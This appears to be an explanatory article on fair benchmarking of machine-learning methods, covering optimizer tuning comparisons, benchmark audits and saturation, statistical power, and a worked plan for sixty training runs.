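Muon beats NAdamW by 31% if developers tune each workload separately, but trails it by 6% if they have to use one configuration for all of them. Both comparisons are fair, and they suit different users. The figures in the third column are somewhat inflated, because the best result from 100 trials is usually partly due to luck.

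The last column is less informative than it looks because the search ranges differed, and a wider range includes more bad settings. DiLoCo seems remarkably safe, but the highest learning rate in its range was only about 3 times the lowest. The range for NAdamW spanned a factor of 500 and the one for AdEMAMix a factor of 10,000. The learning rate was among the two most influential settings almost everywhere, and the best values often differed between workloads. For AdEMAMix, the best learning rates for reconstructing medical scans did not overlap with those for two other workloads.

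### Published defaults and a fair baseline

Several optimizers are designed to set the learning rate automatically. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested them on eight AlgoPerf workloads. With the default settings from papers and public code, one of these methods reached a single target and the rest reached none.

The first test disadvantaged the new methods because they ran without weight decay or scheduled learning-rate decay, while the AdamW and NadamW baselines used settings chosen for these workloads. The team therefore chose settings for the most promising methods in the same way. For each method and each of three training lengths, they drew 200 random configurations, tested each on all eight workloads, and retrained the best three with five seeds. Prodigy and Mechanic, the best learning-rate-free methods,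 had final scores of 0.477 and 0.469, compared with 0.498 for AdamW and 0.480 for NadamW.

The calibrated methods still trailed slightly, but a gap of 0.02 is small when one workload can contribute up to 0.125 to the score. AdamW's score fell to 0.276 and 0.242 at the other two training lengths. The result is good evidence that removing the learning rate had not yet made tuning noticeably easier, but only weak evidence that AdamW is better than Prodigy.

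The choice of baseline is the most useful part of the study for other researchers. A learning-rate-free method would look too weak compared with AdamW tuned separately for each workload, and too strong compared with AdamW at a library's default settings. The fair comparison is with AdamW using one carefully chosen configuration for all workloads, because that also requires no tuning by the user.

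### What the rules cost and leave open

Running all nine workloads to their time limits takes 111 hours on four GPUs, or about 440 GPU-hours. Three repetitions bring that to roughly 1,300 GPU-hours per submission, or less if some runs reach the target and stop early. The sensitivity study needed 3,600 training runs. Few university groups can pay for this themselves, so the approach depends on shared funding.

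The rules also don't require a test of whether settings carry over to new problems. Submitters know the workloads and can choose their settings on them, as happened with the twelfth-placed AdEMAMix entry. The 2025 study had no unseen workloads either. AlgoPerf also doesn't cover tuning a small model and extrapolating to a very large one, which is where the dispute over Muon's speedup arose. The leaderboard has no error bars, and scores depend on which other entries are included. By a rough calculation from the published times, removing the faster Muon entry would swap fourth and fifth place.

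### Matching the remedy to the cause

Other practices address other causes, and most cost much less:

| Cause | Practice | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Plan the test size from the minimum detectable effect | More items and training runs | 11 of 40 leaderboard comparisons had too few items |
| Chance | Release every system's result on every item | Very little | Pairing cut the items needed in the A and B example from 2,630 to 1,130 |
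| Unequal tuning | Fix the number of trials and publish the ranges | Many training runs | LoRA's variants drew level after retuning |
| Heuristic add-ons | Substitution test | A few runs | Random values did as well as a trained network in one solver |
| Tasks or scoring rules that don't require the ability | Random and reduced-input baselines | Usually a few hours | They exposed the StarCraft battles and the fault-detection score |
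| Faulty tests or labels | Audits before and after release | Many hours of expert work | OpenAI found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken |
| Saturation | Retirement criteria | A break in the historical record | Mostly indirect |
| Results that hold in one setting only | Several tasks and model sizes | Multiplies every other cost | SFT and DPO swapped places as models grew |

Most of this evidence shows that a practice reveals problems, not that benchmarks rank methods better after adopting it. The StarCraft case comes closest to showing better rankings, because policies that received no observations of the game failed in the redesigned battles.

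Of the practices in the table, releasing results item by item gives the most benefit for the effort. Other researchers can run the paired test, look for faulty items and check whether two tied systems solve the same problems. Organisers of secret tests can publish a pass or fail for each item number and keep the questions hidden. They should wait until the contest is over, because a competitor who gets this feedback after every attempt can work out the answers by trial and error.

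Random and reduced-input baselines should come before any expensive comparison, because a test that they nearly solve isn't worth tuning two methods for.

Deciding when to retire a benchmark is harder. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that no single score marks saturation, because bunching depends on which models are compared, how the test is run and how noisy it is. A workable criterion would be to stop ranking the leaders when the gap between first and fifth is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. If leading systems disagree on about 13% of items, as A and B do, that effect is around 3 points on a test of 1,000 items. LiveBench's gap of 1.1 points would fall below that threshold, while the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam would be well above it.

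Some tasks have no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends optimisation problems such as making numerical programs run faster, where a system may still improve after matching a human expert. However, several systems could still get stuck at the same speed.

### Few benchmark papers follow the advice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure and 32.4% included a human baseline. In 12.3%, the developers took all their items from whatever data was easily available.

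Twenty-nine experts did the review, but usually only one read each paper in full. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether a paper has error bars is probably easier than judging whether its definitions are contested, so the 16.0% is likely among the more reliable figures. The review ends with papers from 2024, so practice may have changed since, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

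Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with checklists. Some overlap with the table above, such as justifying the sample size and keeping some items secret. Others concern skills that a test unintentionally requires. If a reasoning test also demands a strict answer format, they suggest measuring the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. On GSM8K, they would let models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that an arithmetic slip doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They also recommend studying the errors and changing the benchmark if most failures come from something other than the ability being tested.

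The team has not tested whether benchmarks that follow the checklist rank models more reliably. The checklist items are sensible, but a developer could meet most of them and still have too few questions to separate the top models.

### Trust the ranking, or demand an audit?

Researchers disagree about how much of the current benchmarking system is worth keeping. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argued in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings are more reliable than scores, and he expanded the argument in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in October 2026. But he also criticizes current practice, and Quanta Magazine's interview with him that month, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

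Hardt attributes the disagreement between benchmark rankings to language models' unequal preparation for the tests. In the ImageNet years, everyone trained on the same images. Now each company trains on its own collection of text, and a weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test. He proposes giving every model the same practice first. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tune all models on the same data for each benchmark before testing them, and find that the rankings from different benchmarks then agree better.

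The best objection is that this measures a model's potential, while most people use models as released. A company buying a coding assistant to use right away needs to know which one is better without extra training. Outsiders also often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models, and where they can, the choice of learning rate brings back the problem of unequal tuning.

Hardt is also sceptical about using AI judges as a cheap substitute for human labels. If the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction of its verdicts helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would, so it shrinks the standard error by at most 29%.

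In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Jatin Ganhotra (2026) considers the people who act on benchmark scores and proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, every published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, how the developers checked for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the score on that part should appear too.

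Ganhotra's main examples are OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. He complains that OpenAI announced the faults both times without publishing its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recompute the scores. He wants the same rule for private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal software test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but did not describe the tasks or test any competitor's model.

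Removing faulty tasks makes a benchmark more valid but can make it worse at separating the leaders, which is a serious difficulty for Ganhotra's proposal. OpenAI audited only the tasks that its o3 model often failed, so removing the faulty ones removes mostly hard tasks. The joint leaders of SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. If none of those were among the 82 faulty tasks, each leader would score about 95% on the remaining 418, with only 22 failures left. A public list of unstated requirements would also tell developers what the tests check, so auditors might have to withhold details until a benchmark is retired.

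According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best use of a labelling budget when comparing models is to collect one imperfect label per item. For example, suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a team can afford 3,000 labels. Where two models disagree, a single label favours the right one 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, a net signal of 0.6. A majority vote of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the signal to 0.79 but leaves only 1,000 items. Precision grows with the square root of the number of items, so single labels give a more precise comparison (0.6 × √3,000 ≈ 33) than majority votes (0.79 × √1,000 ≈ 25).

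This holds only if the errors affect both models equally. A faulty software test affects them differently, because it rejects a solution that one model worked out and accepts one that another memorised. Audits are therefore worthwhile where errors can favour particular systems, and much less so where annotators only make random mistakes.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo suggests that the two camps are discussing different uses of a score. Researchers need a compass that points towards better methods, while buyers and regulators need a certificate that a system is good enough, which most benchmarks can't provide. When researchers collected fresh test images for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models hardly changed, so the old scores were a good guide to which models were better but a poor guide to how accurate they would be on new images. This distinction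 explains much of the disagreement, but many buyers also need a compass because they are choosing between two products with similar scores. Koyejo says the ImageNet result proves that rankings can survive a change of test images but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### A plan for sixty training runs

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new training method, A, beats an established one, B, and can do up to 60 training runs. Retraining with a new seed changes either method's score by about 1 point, and the two methods disagree on about 13% of test items, as in the earlier example.

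The team first writes down the smallest lead that would matter, say 2 points, and what it will conclude from each possible result. It then runs a random program and a crude one that sees only part of the input. If either comes close to B, the team looks for a better test before training anything. The 60 runs are divided as follows:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning, 20 settings for each method | 40 |
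| Final comparison, 8 new seeds for each method | 16 |
| A with its new part replaced by a simple rule, 4 seeds | 4 |

The team tunes each method using only validation data. Each method has its own range of learning rates, and if the best rate lies at the edge of that range, the team shifts the range and uses some of the remaining trials to search it. The team then fixes all settings, trains the final models and evaluates them once on the test data.

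With 5,000 test items, the choice of items contributes 0.26 to the squared standard error of the gap, and the seeds contribute 2/8, or 0.25. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.71 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.0 points, as planned. If the team had instead used 58 runs for tuning and trained each final model once, the minimum detectable effect would have been 4.2 points. In the earlier tuning example, the nine extra trials per method would have raised both best scores by the same amount, only about 0.16 points.

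If only 500 items exist, the minimum detectable effect is 4.7 points, and adding seeds cannot bring it below 4.5. The team should look for more items or accept that it can only detect large differences.

If A leads by 2.4 points, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 3.8. This is good evidence that A is better, though its advantage may be smaller than the 2 points that would matter to the team. If A leads by 0.5, the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9. The team can't say which method is better, but it can report that A's lead is probably less than 2 points.

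The team uses the last four runs to test whether the new idea caused the improvement. These runs are enough to detect a contribution of about 2.2 points or more. The team has no runs left to retune the version without the idea, so a drop in its score may be partly due to old settings that no longer fit.

The team publishes the scores, the results for each item and seed, the search ranges and all 40 tuning trials. A second task or a larger model would need its own tuning and roughly double the cost. If that is too expensive, the team should claim an advantage only for the task and model size it tested.
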